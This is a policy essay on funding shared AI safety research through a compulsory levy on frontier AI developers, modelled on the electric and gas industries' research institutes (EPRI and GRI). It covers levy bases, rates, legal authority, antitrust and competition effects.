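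The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs a larger pool called the Alignment Project. It began in July 2025 with over £15 million from a coalition that included Canada's AI safety institute, Amazon Web Services, Anthropic and Schmidt Sciences. AISI announced another £12 million along with the first 60 grants, bringing the total to £27 million. OpenAI gave about £5.6 million of the total, according to Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026). Capacity expected a second round of grants later in 2026, but AISI's *The Alignment Project* describes a similar programme that year as "unlikely". AISI still expects to make other academic grants.

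In 1982 alone, EPRI's members were due to pay more than five times what these two pools have raised in total. The forum's members have also agreed to share safety information, which might serve some of the same purpose as NSAC's warnings to nuclear plants, but *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) found very few public details about how the sharing works.

### What the companies have to do

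No American law appears to make AI developers pay for shared safety research. California has regulated the largest developers since January 2026, but its law deals mainly with public reporting of capabilities, risks and safety incidents, according to *A.G. File No. 2025-034* (2026) from the California Legislative Analyst's Office.

On 29 September 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, 2026), which uses the Trump administration's preferred name for AI. The accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026), as well as protections against AI systems gaining unintended access (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026).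 These terms concern each company's own conduct, and because the accord is voluntary, it could not compel anyone to pay for shared research.

Some of the signatories do plan to fund a joint body. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hope to launch a Standards Authority for Frontier AI by early 2027, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026), an article based on reporting by The Information. It would be modelled on FINRA, the organisation through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. It would reportedly set standards for testing models, reporting incidents and certifying auditors.

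Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had proposed something similar in July. His *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (2026) called for federal oversight and substantial funding that would "likely mostly come from industry". Fortune (2026) suggested that the White House would like having the labs pay instead of the taxpayer. The money would pay for testing, though a body that writes its own tests also needs some research into what to test for.

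The electric utilities founded EPRI to avoid a federal tax, but the AI companies' motives seem different. They first wanted a body with federal oversight and turned to self-regulation after a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration.

### Taxes, credits and quotas

Most proposals to tax AI would spend the money on something other than safety research. Greg Casar's House bill would tax AI companies on their revenue or on tokens, the word fragments a model takes in and produces. The money would fund jobs if AI caused mass unemployment, according to *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026). Governments also worry about their own income. The Congressional Budget Office expects payroll taxes to raise $1.8 trillion in 2026 and corporate taxes to raise $404 billion, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax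 AI. Defining How Is Elusive*.

Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, give three reasons for taxing AI: to discourage harm, to share costs and gains more fairly, and to pay for oversight. Paying for oversight comes closest to a research levy, because they point out that many oversight plans depend on auditing and measurement methods that are still immature. Other writers have suggested taxing the data developers use to train models, partly to slow AI development, and spending some of the proceeds on safety research.

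A proposed California ballot initiative, the *California AI Worker Protection Act* (2026), contained the most detailed design. It would have created a state commission to regulate frontier AI companies and a California AI Safety Fund, which, despite its name, was for running the commission. Each company would have paid a registration fee and then a yearly assessment of up to 0.5 per cent of its California revenue or, in some cases, an amount based on its research spending in the state. The Legislative Analyst's Office expected the commission to cost tens of millions of dollars a year. The initiative did not reach the November 2026 ballot, according to Ballotpedia's *California Establish AI Safety Commission Initiative (2026)*.

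Tax credits would reward companies for doing safety research themselves. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, proposed a 25 per cent credit in 2025. To qualify, a company would have to spend more on safety and security research than it had the year before, publish the results with any necessary redactions, and maintain a publicly available policy on managing risk. The credit would end after ten years unless Congress renewed it.

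Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Security Tax Incentive* does not specify whether the credit would cover only the increase in a company's qualifying research spending, or all of that spending once it passes last year's level. For a company that spent $100 million last year and spends $140 million this year, the credit would be worth $10 million under the first reading and $35 million under the second. Under the second, the same company could get a credit of about $25 million by spending just one dollar more than last year. The credit would do little for a company that was losing money and owed no income tax, unless the government paid it in cash.

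The group wanted Congress to include the credit in its 2025 budget package (Axios, 2025). The law Congress passed that July made research spending in general easier to deduct but created no credit for AI safety.

Two law professors, Mirit Eyal-Cohen and Yonathan Arbel, proposed a broader scheme. Their 2025 draft, summarised in TaxProf Blog's *Eyal & Arbel*, combined credits for safety research and for customers who bought safe AI with escalating tax penalties for companies that broke the rules, and used the penalties to fund public safety research. The published version, *Racing to Safety* (2026), would fund public safety initiatives by taking back tax benefits from unsafe developers. They argue that credits can make safety research profitable without making other AI research unprofitable, which matters to politicians who worry about losing a race with China. But a fund financed by penalties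 shrinks as companies start to comply, even if the research is still needed.

A third approach sets a minimum share for safety. *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* (October 2023), by Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues, called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least one-third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. A minimum share of computing would be a levy in kind. In 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposed that developers reserve such a share for safety research that they carry out openly, according to *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026).

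Companies have a poor record of keeping voluntary promises of this sort. Americans for Responsible Innovation points out that OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to a new safety team in 2023, then disbanded the team less than a year later.

None of these proposals appears to draw on EPRI or GRI. EPRI has started a shared project on AI, but its purpose is to help power companies use AI safely. EPRI's *SAFERai.power* describes a common method for assessing risks, so that each company need not invent its own. The project had more than 25 founding members when EPRI announced it in August 2026, according to the American Public Power Association.

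### Who would owe the levy

FERC wanted to spread GRI's costs over the broadest possible base. A levy on everyone who uses AI would reach most of the economy, so it makes more sense to charge the companies that develop the most capable models and let them pass on what they can to their customers.

Congress could decide which companies pay the levy by using the test in California's current law, which puts its heaviest duties on developers that have more than $500 million in yearly revenue and have trained a model with more than a set amount of computing. The levy could apply only to revenue above $500 million. At a rate of 0.3 per cent, a company with revenue of $600 million would then owe $300,000. If the levy applied to all revenue, a company would owe $1.5 million as soon as it crossed the threshold.

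Cloud companies and chip makers also profit from AI, but a developer pays its cloud company out of its own revenue, so charging both the levy would count some of the same activity twice. GRI's members avoided a similar problem by not adding the surcharge to gas they delivered to one another.

### What to charge

| Levy base | Advantage | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| AI revenue | Companies already keep audited accounts | Google and Meta sell many products in which AI is only one part |
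| Computing | Covers research that earns no money yet | Developers would have to measure and report it |
| Tokens | Easy to count, like units of gas | A fixed charge takes no account of price |
| Training data | Reaches developers that give their models away | Companies may disagree about what counts, and some data is much more useful than the rest |
| Data-centre electricity | Utilities already meter it | The meter cannot separate AI from other computing |

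The gas surcharge was a fixed number of cents per unit, which would work badly for tokens because competition and better technology can cut their price quickly. A charge of 0.3 cents per million tokens is 0.3 per cent of the price when a million tokens cost $1, but 3 per cent when they cost 10 cents. The regulator would have to keep changing the charge.

Virginia has already approved a tax on data centres' electricity use, according to Faivre and Cen. They write that taxing electricity encourages companies to use less of it, but could also lead them to move their computing to places with lower taxes. They see a more general problem in deciding what counts as AI. The electricity used to run a search engine, for instance, also helps produce data that a company might use to train a model.

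A levy on computing has a clear advantage over a levy on revenue because it also covers computing that doesn't serve paying customers. According to *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, one frontier developer's 2026 accounts show that at least 73 per cent of its spending on computing went to such uses. If the risks come mainly from training new models, a revenue levy misses most of the activity that causes them. A company could train a very powerful model and owe nothing until it started selling it.

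Revenue is still the better base to start with, because the levy is meant to raise steady money for research and tax authorities already know how to check revenue. For companies like Google, the law would need a rule for dividing revenue between AI and everything else. It could let such a company either declare its AI revenue or pay on its computing at a rate that would raise about the same amount from a typical developer.

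### What it would raise

Utilities spent about 0.3 per cent of their revenue on research in 1994. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, according to a securities filing that Fortune reported that November. At 0.3 per cent, Anthropic would owe:

$17 billion × 0.003 = $51 million a quarter, or about $204 million a year

That is roughly as much in one quarter, from one company, as the AI Safety Fund and the Alignment Project have raised altogether.

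| Rate | Where the rate comes from | Yearly yield from Anthropic |
|---|---|---:|
| 0.3% | Average utility research spending, 1994 | $204 million |
| 0.5% | Maximum in the California initiative | $340 million |
| 1% | State commissioners' target for utilities, 1992 | $680 million |

These figures are based on annual revenue of four times the third quarter's, with no exemption for the first $500 million. Exempting that amount would save Anthropic $1.5 million at the lowest rate. The California initiative would have raised less than the table shows because it counted only revenue from California.

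GRI's 1992 budget was $200 million, almost the same as a levy of 0.3 per cent on Anthropic's revenue would raise. Adjusted for inflation, that budget would be about $460 million in 2025, and Anthropic alone would have to pay about 0.68 per cent of its revenue to match it. If OpenAI, Google and others paid too, a rate of 0.3 per cent might well be enough.

If Anthropic passed the full 0.3 per cent on to customers, a $20 monthly subscription would rise by 6 cents. But it might not be able to do so. Its operating loss in that quarter was $567 million, and would have been 9 per cent larger if it had absorbed the whole levy.

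Bengio and colleagues suggested spending a third of research budgets on safety and ethics. For a company that spends half its revenue on research, that would be about 17 per cent of revenue, some 55 times as much as a levy of 0.3 per cent. The company's own staff could do that work, however, whereas a levy pays for research that every developer can use.

A fixed percentage would also make the fund's income unpredictable. Anthropic's quarterly revenue had been $1.4 billion a year earlier, when the same rate would have raised $4.2 million. Few research organisations could make good use of twelve times as much money with one year's notice, and a laboratory that hired more staff might have to dismiss them if the fund's income later fell.

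GRI's method would work better. FERC first approved a budget, then set the charge needed to raise it. If the law allows $300 million a year and the companies that owe the levy have combined AI revenue of $200 billion, the rate is 0.15 per cent. If their revenue falls by a quarter, the rate rises to 0.2 per cent and the laboratories still get $300 million. A maximum rate in the law would protect companies if revenue collapsed.

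### Who would collect and spend it

Tax authorities are the obvious choice to collect the levy. Faivre and Cen point out that companies already know how to file and pay taxes, and that governments know how to audit them. A FINRA-style body could also collect the levy along with its members' dues, but only if the law made membership compulsory. As planned, the Standards Authority would have no government oversight, and its enforcement powers remain undecided, according to Stan's article.

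The research body should be separate from the body that collects the levy. A non-profit that hires outside laboratories, as EPRI and GRI did, could start quickly because universities and small organisations already compete for AI safety grants. The AI Safety Fund rejected about nine proposals for every one it supported. Some of those were presumably weak, but more funding would probably attract researchers willing to use it.

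The Frontier Model Forum has made such grants, but its members are the companies that would pay the levy. If they controlled the new body, they could steer it away from research that might show their products to be dangerous. But the companies also know things that outsiders don't, such as which safety methods fail on the newest models, so they could advise on projects, as utility staff did at EPRI, and hold a minority of seats on the board. Independent researchers and public representatives could hold the rest. Under its 1998 settlement, GRI had to give a third of its board seats to consumers and the public.

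Five-year budgets would suit the work better than GRI's yearly approvals, and Congress could still change or close the research body at each renewal.

Money alone may not be enough, because some experiments need a frontier model and a lot of computing. The average grant in the AI Safety Fund's second round, half a million dollars, is too small to train such a model. The law could let developers pay part of the levy by giving outside researchers computing time and access to unreleased models. It would need to set the price of that computing time, or companies might offer old chips and value them as if they were new.

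### Which research would qualify

The eight areas covered by Americans for Responsible Innovation's credit include governance, privacy, bias and human-AI collaboration, as well as alignment, the study of how to make AI systems act according to human values. Such a broad list would let a company claim the credit for a lot of ordinary product development. Some methods also serve both safety and commercial purposes. For example, training models on people's judgements of their answers made chatbots less likely to say harmful things and much easier to sell.

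FERC's 1997 test for core research would suit a levy, because it favoured research whose benefits were widely spread and hard for one company to capture. The levy could fund a method of detecting when a model is deceiving its users, or an investigation of an accident that might happen again at other companies. A developer's pre-release tests of its own product would not qualify, because the developer should pay for those anyway.

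The research body could reserve part of its budget for long-term or speculative projects, as EPRI does. An independent board would be freer to take risks than EPRI's members are, but it might still prefer low-risk projects when its budget was due for renewal.

### Publication and audit

The levy would be mandatory, so there would be little reason to restrict the results to companies that paid. The body could publish its findings by default, with exceptions for those that would help someone build a weapon or attack a computer system. When researchers found a flaw in several companies' models, they could warn the developers first and publish after a fixed delay, such as the 90 days that many security researchers give software companies.

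Auditors would need to check whether each company had cut its own safety research, as well as whether it had paid the right amount. Suppose a developer spends $100 million a year on its own safety research and then owes a levy of $51 million. If it cuts its own spending to $49 million, the total stays the same and the levy has added no money, though shared research might still be more useful because other companies can see it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's rule about exceeding the previous year's spending could help. A milder version would require companies to report their safety spending each year, using a common definition, so that Congress could see whether it had fallen.

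Evaluators also need access to the research records, and getting it was a problem in California. An AI levy could avoid this by requiring grant recipients to report their methods, costs and failures in a standard form from the start.

### Why it would take a new law

State commissions and FERC could approve research charges because they already had the power to set the companies' prices. Nobody has that power over AI developers, so an agency cannot add a research charge to their prices, and no cost recovery protects them if customers refuse to pay more.

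Federal agencies have a general power to charge fees, but it is narrow. In *National Cable Television Association v. United States* (1974), the Supreme Court held that such a fee should reflect the value of the service to the company that pays it. On that basis, an agency might be able to charge a developer for testing its model. A charge to fund research that benefits everybody would look more like a tax, which needs clear authority from Congress.

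If Congress gives that authority, the difference between a tax and a fee matters less. A pipeline company challenged the federal pipeline safety fee, arguing that it was really a tax and that Congress had wrongly handed its taxing power to the Department of Transportation. In *Skinner v. Mid-America Pipeline Co.* (1989), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that Congress could delegate the power to set either a tax or a fee if it gave enough guidance. Congress had done so by specifying which bases the department could use to calculate the levy and limiting the total to 105 per cent of the programme's budget.

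The court went further in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), upholding by six votes to three a charge for which Congress had set no rate or maximum. Telephone companies must pay the charge into a fund that subsidises service for poor and rural customers, schools and libraries. A private non-profit does the calculations behind the charge, but the court accepted the arrangement because the law described what the money was for and the Federal Communications Commission kept the final decision. An AI research body could probably propose its own budget, as GRI did, if a federal agency had to approve it.

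The label still affects how a levy gets through Congress. Tax bills have to start in the House of Representatives. Faivre and Cen see an advantage in budget reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass tax and spending measures by a simple majority. Most other bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to overcome a filibuster. But senators can remove provisions from a reconciliation bill if their effect on the budget is merely incidental to another purpose. The levy would probably survive, but rules on publication or the make-up of the board might not.

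States could act alone, but for them too it matters whether the levy counts as a tax. Under Proposition 26, which California's voters approved in 2010, most compulsory state charges are taxes unless they fit an exception, such as covering the reasonable cost of regulation. A tax needs a two-thirds vote in each house of the legislature. An assessment to run a safety commission might qualify as a regulatory fee, but a levy for general research would be less likely to.

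### Can companies refuse to pay for speech?

American farmers already pay compulsory levies for shared research and advertising, and some have gone to court over the advertising. In *United States v. United Foods* (2001), a mushroom company objected to funding advertisements for mushrooms in general, because it wanted customers to think its own were better. The Supreme Court agreed that the levy violated the company's freedom of speech. The Court had upheld a similar levy on California fruit growers in 1997, but that levy was part of a wider system that already restricted how the growers could compete, whereas most of the mushroom money went on advertising.

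Four years later, in *Johanns v. Livestock Marketing Association* (2005), the court upheld the use of a levy of $1 on each head of cattle to pay for beef advertisements. Unlike in the earlier case, the Department of Agriculture controlled the message, so the court treated the advertisements as the government's own speech. People cannot refuse to pay a tax because they disagree with what the government says.

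Neither case was about laboratory research, which is different from advertising. But an AI safety institute would publish its findings, and it might report that a particular company's models were dangerous. That company could argue that it was being forced to pay for speech against itself.

The safest legal answer is to give a federal agency control over what the institute publishes, as in the beef case. But an administration that wanted to play down AI risks could then suppress the institute's findings. An ordinary tax would reduce this problem, because the government would grant the money to researchers who publish under their own names, much as it already does in medicine. Congress would then have to keep the money from being spent on something else.

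A levy could also be part of a wider law on testing and incident reporting that bans spending the money on lobbying or advertising. The institute could then argue that its publications were a minor part of a regulatory programme, as in the 1997 fruit case. This design is less certain to survive a legal challenge than a tax, but it would give the researchers more freedom to choose what they publish.

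### If AI developers were utilities

Congress could instead create a commission to regulate developers' prices and let it include the cost of research in them. The courts allowed GRI's charges only if the customers who paid them benefited as customers. Much of the most important safety research could fail that test if the commission had to apply it.

| Research | Main benefit | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
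| Preventing leaks of customers' data | Paying customers | Pass |
| Detecting false or deceptive answers | Paying customers and the people they advise | Probably pass |
| Stopping criminals from using models to attack hospitals | Hospitals and patients | Probably fail |
| Keeping control of much more capable future models | Everybody, including people not yet born | Probably fail |

The very large number of people who use AI would do little to justify a levy. Many pay nothing, so they are not ratepayers. Those who do pay would benefit from avoiding a catastrophe in the same way as everyone else, and the D.C. Circuit refused to count cleaner air as a benefit to ratepayers because the general public shared it.

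Developers could reply that a serious accident might lead the government to shut their services down, so preventing one would protect customers' access to services they rely on. This argument is reasonable for research on accidents that are likely within a few years, but weaker for dangers that may come only with models nobody has built yet. Even so, the courts let existing gas customers pay for some research that would mainly help future ones.

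Congress could avoid the problem by writing into the law that public safety counts as a benefit, whoever receives it. Its 1992 exception for gas vehicles did not go that far. The GRI test would suit AI safety in one respect. It assumes that research will succeed, so a commission could fund a valuable project with only one chance in twenty of working.

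## How competition between AI developers would strain a levy

Pipelines began leaving GRI when they had to absorb its surcharge to match the prices of rivals that did not owe it. Utilities cut their payments to EPRI because they expected to face competition soon. AI developers already compete, so a levy on them would come under this pressure from its first year. AI developers also have more reason than utilities ever had to hide useful results from one another.

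### Who would bear a levy of 0.5 per cent

Suppose a developer sells $10 billion of AI services a year. Running the models for customers costs $4 billion, and research and other fixed costs come to $5 billion, leaving a profit of $1 billion. The table shows how a levy of 0.5 per cent of revenue would affect a customer who used to spend $1,000, assuming customers buy as much as before.

| Situation | Customer pays | Developer keeps | Developer's yearly profit |
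|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No levy | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1 billion |
| Every rival owes the levy, and all raise their prices | $1,005.03 | $1,000 | $1 billion |
| A rival outside the levy still charges $1,000, and the developer matches it | $1,000 | $995 | $950 million |

If the developer matches an untaxed rival's price, its shareholders pay the whole levy. It could instead raise its price by $5.03 and lose some customers. Each 1 per cent of sales it loses reduces its profit by $60 million ($100 million in revenue, less the $40 million it no longer spends on running the models). Matching the rival's price costs $50 million, so the developer does better to raise its price if that would drive away less than about 0.8 per cent of its sales. A company would probably pass the levy on to customers if its model were clearly better than its rival's, and absorb it if the two were much alike.

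A percentage levy would be easier on companies that discount than the gas surcharge was. GRI's members owed the same number of cents on a sale however low the price, but an AI developer that halved its price for a large customer would owe half as much on that sale.

### Half a per cent when prices are collapsing

AI prices fall so fast that few customers would notice the levy. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) report the research group Epoch AI's calculations of the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. That cost fell by about 47 per cent a quarter, or thirteenfold a year. At that rate, prices fall by 0.5 per cent in about 17 hours.

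The price of a given level of performance falls fastest when that level is new, and the decline slows considerably over two years. Even at the slower rate, the levy would equal little more than one day's fall in price.

Customers' bills do not fall thirteenfold, because people move to newer models and give them harder work. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the cost of running frontier models rises 3- to 18-fold a year, even though any fixed level of performance gets cheaper. A levy of half a per cent is tiny compared with either change.

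A developer that owes the levy stays at a disadvantage as prices fall, because its untaxed rival's prices are falling too. But AI developers are seldom so evenly matched that a levy of 0.5 per cent would decide a sale. If costs fall thirteenfold a year, a developer one month behind its rival in efficiency has costs about 24 per cent higher, a difference nearly fifty times the levy. By contrast, the surcharge in the earlier pipeline example was about 5 per cent of the transport price, and the factory could get its energy elsewhere.

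### Developers and uses that a levy could miss

A levy on American companies alone would leave out some close competitors. Stanford University's AI institute (Stanford HAI, 2026) reports ratings from March 2026 based on people's votes between models. Anthropic scored 1,503, while the Chinese companies Alibaba and DeepSeek scored 1,449 and 1,424. If the ratings work like chess ratings, people would prefer Anthropic's answer to Alibaba's about 58 per cent of the time. Many buyers might accept a slightly worse model for a large saving, but probably not for one of 0.5 per cent.

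Congress could put foreign developers on equal terms with American ones by charging them the levy on their sales to American customers. The levy would be hard to collect from a company with no office or assets in the United States, though Congress could instead charge an American cloud company that resold the model.

A levy is harder to collect on open-weight models, because their developers publish the trained model and anybody with suitable hardware can run it without buying anything from them. A cloud company that runs the model for customers can owe the levy on those sales, but nobody can collect it from a person who runs the model at home. In 2025 the best open models that could run on a consumer graphics chip were a year or less behind the frontier, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*.

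The economist Alex Tabarrok thinks the threat from open models is smaller than it looks. In *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (2026), he points out that frontier developers keep making their own models cheaper to run at any given level of performance. Open models probably do limit what companies can charge for last year's abilities. But customers who switch to them usually want to save much more than half a per cent, so the levy would lose some revenue to open models but cause little of the switching.

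Whether a developer could avoid the levy by relocating would depend on how Congress defined it. A developer could avoid a levy on companies with headquarters or laboratories in the United States by moving them abroad, but moving to London or Singapore would not reduce what it owed under a levy on sales to American customers.

The largest gap in a revenue levy is developers' use of their own models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford as saying that AI companies have unreleased models more powerful than their public ones and run AI with far more computing power than outsiders do. Stewart (2026), in Epoch AI's newsletter *The Epoch Brief*, describes OpenAI's internal spending on AI coding as "soaring".

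A charge on computing would cover this work. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. A 0.5 per cent levy would raise about $50 million from that spending, compared with $85 million from the company's revenue.

### Looking for something like a wire

California's research charge is hard to avoid because a household that changes its electricity supplier still uses the same wires. AI has no single network of this kind, but most developers need chips and data centres, and most want to sell to Americans.

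| Where to collect | Why it is hard to avoid | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | A few companies supply most of them | Chips already installed, smuggled chips and foreign alternatives |
| Data centres | Large sites are hard to hide | Computing done abroad |
| Sales to American customers | It makes no difference where the developer is based | In-house use and models that people run themselves |

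A charge on chips would cover in-house use and open models, and the government would have few companies to audit. At 0.5 per cent, a $40,000 chip would cost $200 more. But developers would pay when they bought chips, so the fund would receive a lot of money during building booms and little afterwards. The law would also need a way to value chips that a company designs for its own use, as Google does.

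The Constitution forbids Congress to tax exports, so the levy could not cover chips that American companies shipped to foreign developers. Officials also could not rely on sales records to know where chips end up. Stewart's newsletter reports trade data suggesting that smugglers sent $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia. Those buyers were evading an export ban, however, and avoiding a levy of half a per cent would not justify that much effort.

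China could use its own chips as a substitute, but only to a limited extent for now. Epoch AI estimates that a large Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7 per cent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's largest site in Tennessee.

Data centres are easier to find than chips, but companies can choose where to build new ones. Training is especially easy to move because it does not have to happen near the model's users. A levy of half a per cent of Anthropic's computing costs would come to roughly $200 million a year. That is worth some effort to avoid, but it is small compared with the cost of building elsewhere and the delay in getting power.

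A levy on sales to American customers would be most like the wires charge, because domestic and foreign suppliers would pay the same rate. American developers would not owe it on exports, so it would not put them at a disadvantage to untaxed rivals abroad. However, its base would be narrower, and if half of developers' revenue came from other countries, the rate would have to double to raise as much as a levy on all revenue. None of these options fully replaces a network, but a charge on domestic sales, combined with one on computing that developers use themselves, would leave the fewest large gaps.

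### What rivals can safely share

An AI safety institute would have to consider what a rival or a criminal could do with each of its findings. Accident reports are among the easiest to share. If an AI agent deletes a customer's files because it misunderstood an instruction, a warning helps other developers avoid the same fault without helping them build a more capable model. Developers can usually share testing methods too, but they may have to keep the exact questions secret so that nobody trains a model on the answers.

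Publishing a way to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards is dangerous, because criminals could use it before developers fix the weakness. Findings that make a model both safer and more capable are the most commercially difficult to share. For example, a better method of getting a model to check its own reasoning would prevent some harmful mistakes, and every rival would want it for its next product.

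The joint work developers have made public has mostly avoided these difficulties. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models, but only on those already released, as Nicholas Felstead notes in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*. In September 2026 OpenAI's policy chief said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026).

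Companies have shown more to METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. For its first Frontier Risk Report, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and read the models' written reasoning. METR prepared a private report for each company. The companies could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control over the public report.

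METR's November 2026 study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, shows the limits of this approach. Anthropic provided data on how it trains its models, how much computing power it uses and how its unreleased models perform, and METR interviewed staff. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR said the company wanted to protect information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Mowshowitz notes that the missing material included the analysis of what might slow the acceleration.

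A British parliamentary committee asked Anthropic to explain. White (2026), its head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that Anthropic could not give the committee the unredacted report. She accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify.

Anthropic's reason is plausible. If some of its methods have doubled the speed of its research, publishing them could speed up a dangerous race. But the same redactions protect its commercial lead, and outsiders cannot tell how much each motive mattered. The missing evidence also matters for assessing risk. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

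A levy would pay for more studies like this, but it would not give researchers the right to see or publish anything. Congress would have to grant that right separately. Congress could let a federal agency inspect the unredacted evidence, and let the institute publish its conclusions with a note wherever a redaction affected them. METR could include such notes only because Anthropic agreed.

### Would developers cut their own safety research?

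A government levy can replace voluntary gifts instead of adding to them, a standard result in economics that Theodore Bergstrom, Lawrence Blume and Hal Varian set out in *On the Private Provision of Public Goods* (1986). Suppose two developers each give $10 million a year to a safety fund, and the government starts taking $6 million a year from each for the same fund. If they care only about the fund's total, each cuts its gift to $4 million, and the fund still has $20 million. The levy adds money only if it takes more than they were giving or charges companies that gave nothing. If it took $30 million from each developer, the gifts would stop and the fund would have $60 million.

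This is not a serious problem for the existing safety funds, because a levy could replace all their money many times over.

Companies' internal safety work is more at risk, though a levy could either reduce or increase it. A shared tool for detecting deceptive answers might let a developer close the team that was building its own. But shared research that revealed a new kind of deception would give every developer more work, as the investigation of Three Mile Island did for nuclear plants.

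Economists have also studied whether companies do more research when they co-operate. In *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers* (1988), Claude d'Aspremont and Alexis Jacquemin modelled two companies that first choose how much research to do and then compete to sell the same product. If a company's research cuts its own costs by $1, it also cuts its rival's costs by β dollars, where β is between 0 (the rival learns nothing) and 1 (the rival learns everything).

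A company's research gives its rival some of the savings but also makes the company a stronger competitor. In this model, the benefit to the rival outweighs the harm when β is above one-half. Companies that choose their research separately ignore both effects, while companies that choose it jointly take them into account. Choosing jointly therefore leads to more research when β is above one-half and less when it is below.

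The table uses a simple version of the model. Customers would pay at most $10 more than it currently costs to make the first unit, the price falls by $1 for each extra unit sold, and cutting costs by x dollars per unit requires 2x² dollars of research.

| Share of savings that reaches the rival (β) | Cost cut per company, acting alone | Cost cut per company, choosing jointly |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.2 | $1.14 | $0.72 |
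| 0.5 | $0.95 | $0.95 |
| 0.8 | $0.76 | $1.22 |

Michael Katz's *An Analysis of Cooperative Research and Development* (1986) examined groups of companies that share the cost of research and its results. Sharing the cost encourages research because each member pays only part of it. But if the members compete fiercely, lower production costs mostly lead to lower prices, so the members may jointly prefer to do less research. Katz found that industry-wide agreements were most likely to benefit society when competition was weak, when results would spread anyway, and when the research was basic.

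AI safety research meets some of these conditions. Much of it is basic, and published results spread easily, but competition between developers is fierce. The models also cover research that cuts production costs, whereas safety research mainly prevents harm, some of it to people who buy nothing from the developer. Their most useful lesson for a levy is that a fixed budget would stop developers from jointly cutting total spending, but developers who ran the institute could still steer it away from findings that would make them compete harder.

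### What antitrust law allows

In both models, companies share research and then compete for customers. American law permits similar arrangements. The Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts automatically condemn agreements to fix prices, limit output or divide markets, but they judge most others by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

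Congress passed the National Cooperative Research Act in 1984 because companies feared that joint research would get them sued. It extended the law to joint production in 1993. Felstead explains that courts must judge research ventures under the rule of reason, and that companies can limit their liability by notifying the government. A venture that caused $100 million of harm would then owe $100 million instead of the usual triple damages. The law does not cover unnecessary exchanges of information about prices and costs, or agreements to restrict sales.

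Joint safety testing would probably qualify, but an agreement to protect safety budgets by keeping prices up could be illegal price-fixing. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a society of engineers' argument that its ban on competitive bidding was justified because low prices would lead to unsafe work. Developers therefore could not agree among themselves to pass a levy on to customers, and each would have to set its own price. But if Congress required them all to pay the levy, they would not need a private agreement to make the cost equal.

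The antitrust dispute in 2026 was mostly about slowing AI development. On 18 September, a private lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI of agreeing to do so (Hetzscholdt, 2026). Companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption, and the Trump administration called the request "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). In July, Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff had proposed a much narrower exemption for sharing information about threats (Mills, 2026, *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*).

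Most of the antitrust experts surveyed for *AI & Antitrust* (2026), by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, opposed a formal antitrust exemption but wanted guidance from regulators. One warned of a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications". The lawyer Evan Miller thinks companies already have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests (*4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*).

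A research levy could probably work without an antitrust exemption, since it would not require anyone to delay releasing a model, but government guidance would still be useful. The government withdrew its guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and was still preparing new ones in July 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). Even with new guidelines, private plaintiffs could sue, so the institute would need rules against discussing release dates and prices at its meetings.

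### Advantages that pipelines and utilities lacked

A few developers could provide most of the money for an AI levy, whereas EPRI had hundreds of sponsors. Each developer would receive a larger share of the benefits, and auditors would have fewer accounts to check. But a few very rich companies can lobby effectively against a charge. If one of four equal payers won an exemption, the fund would lose a quarter of its income unless the other three each paid a third more.

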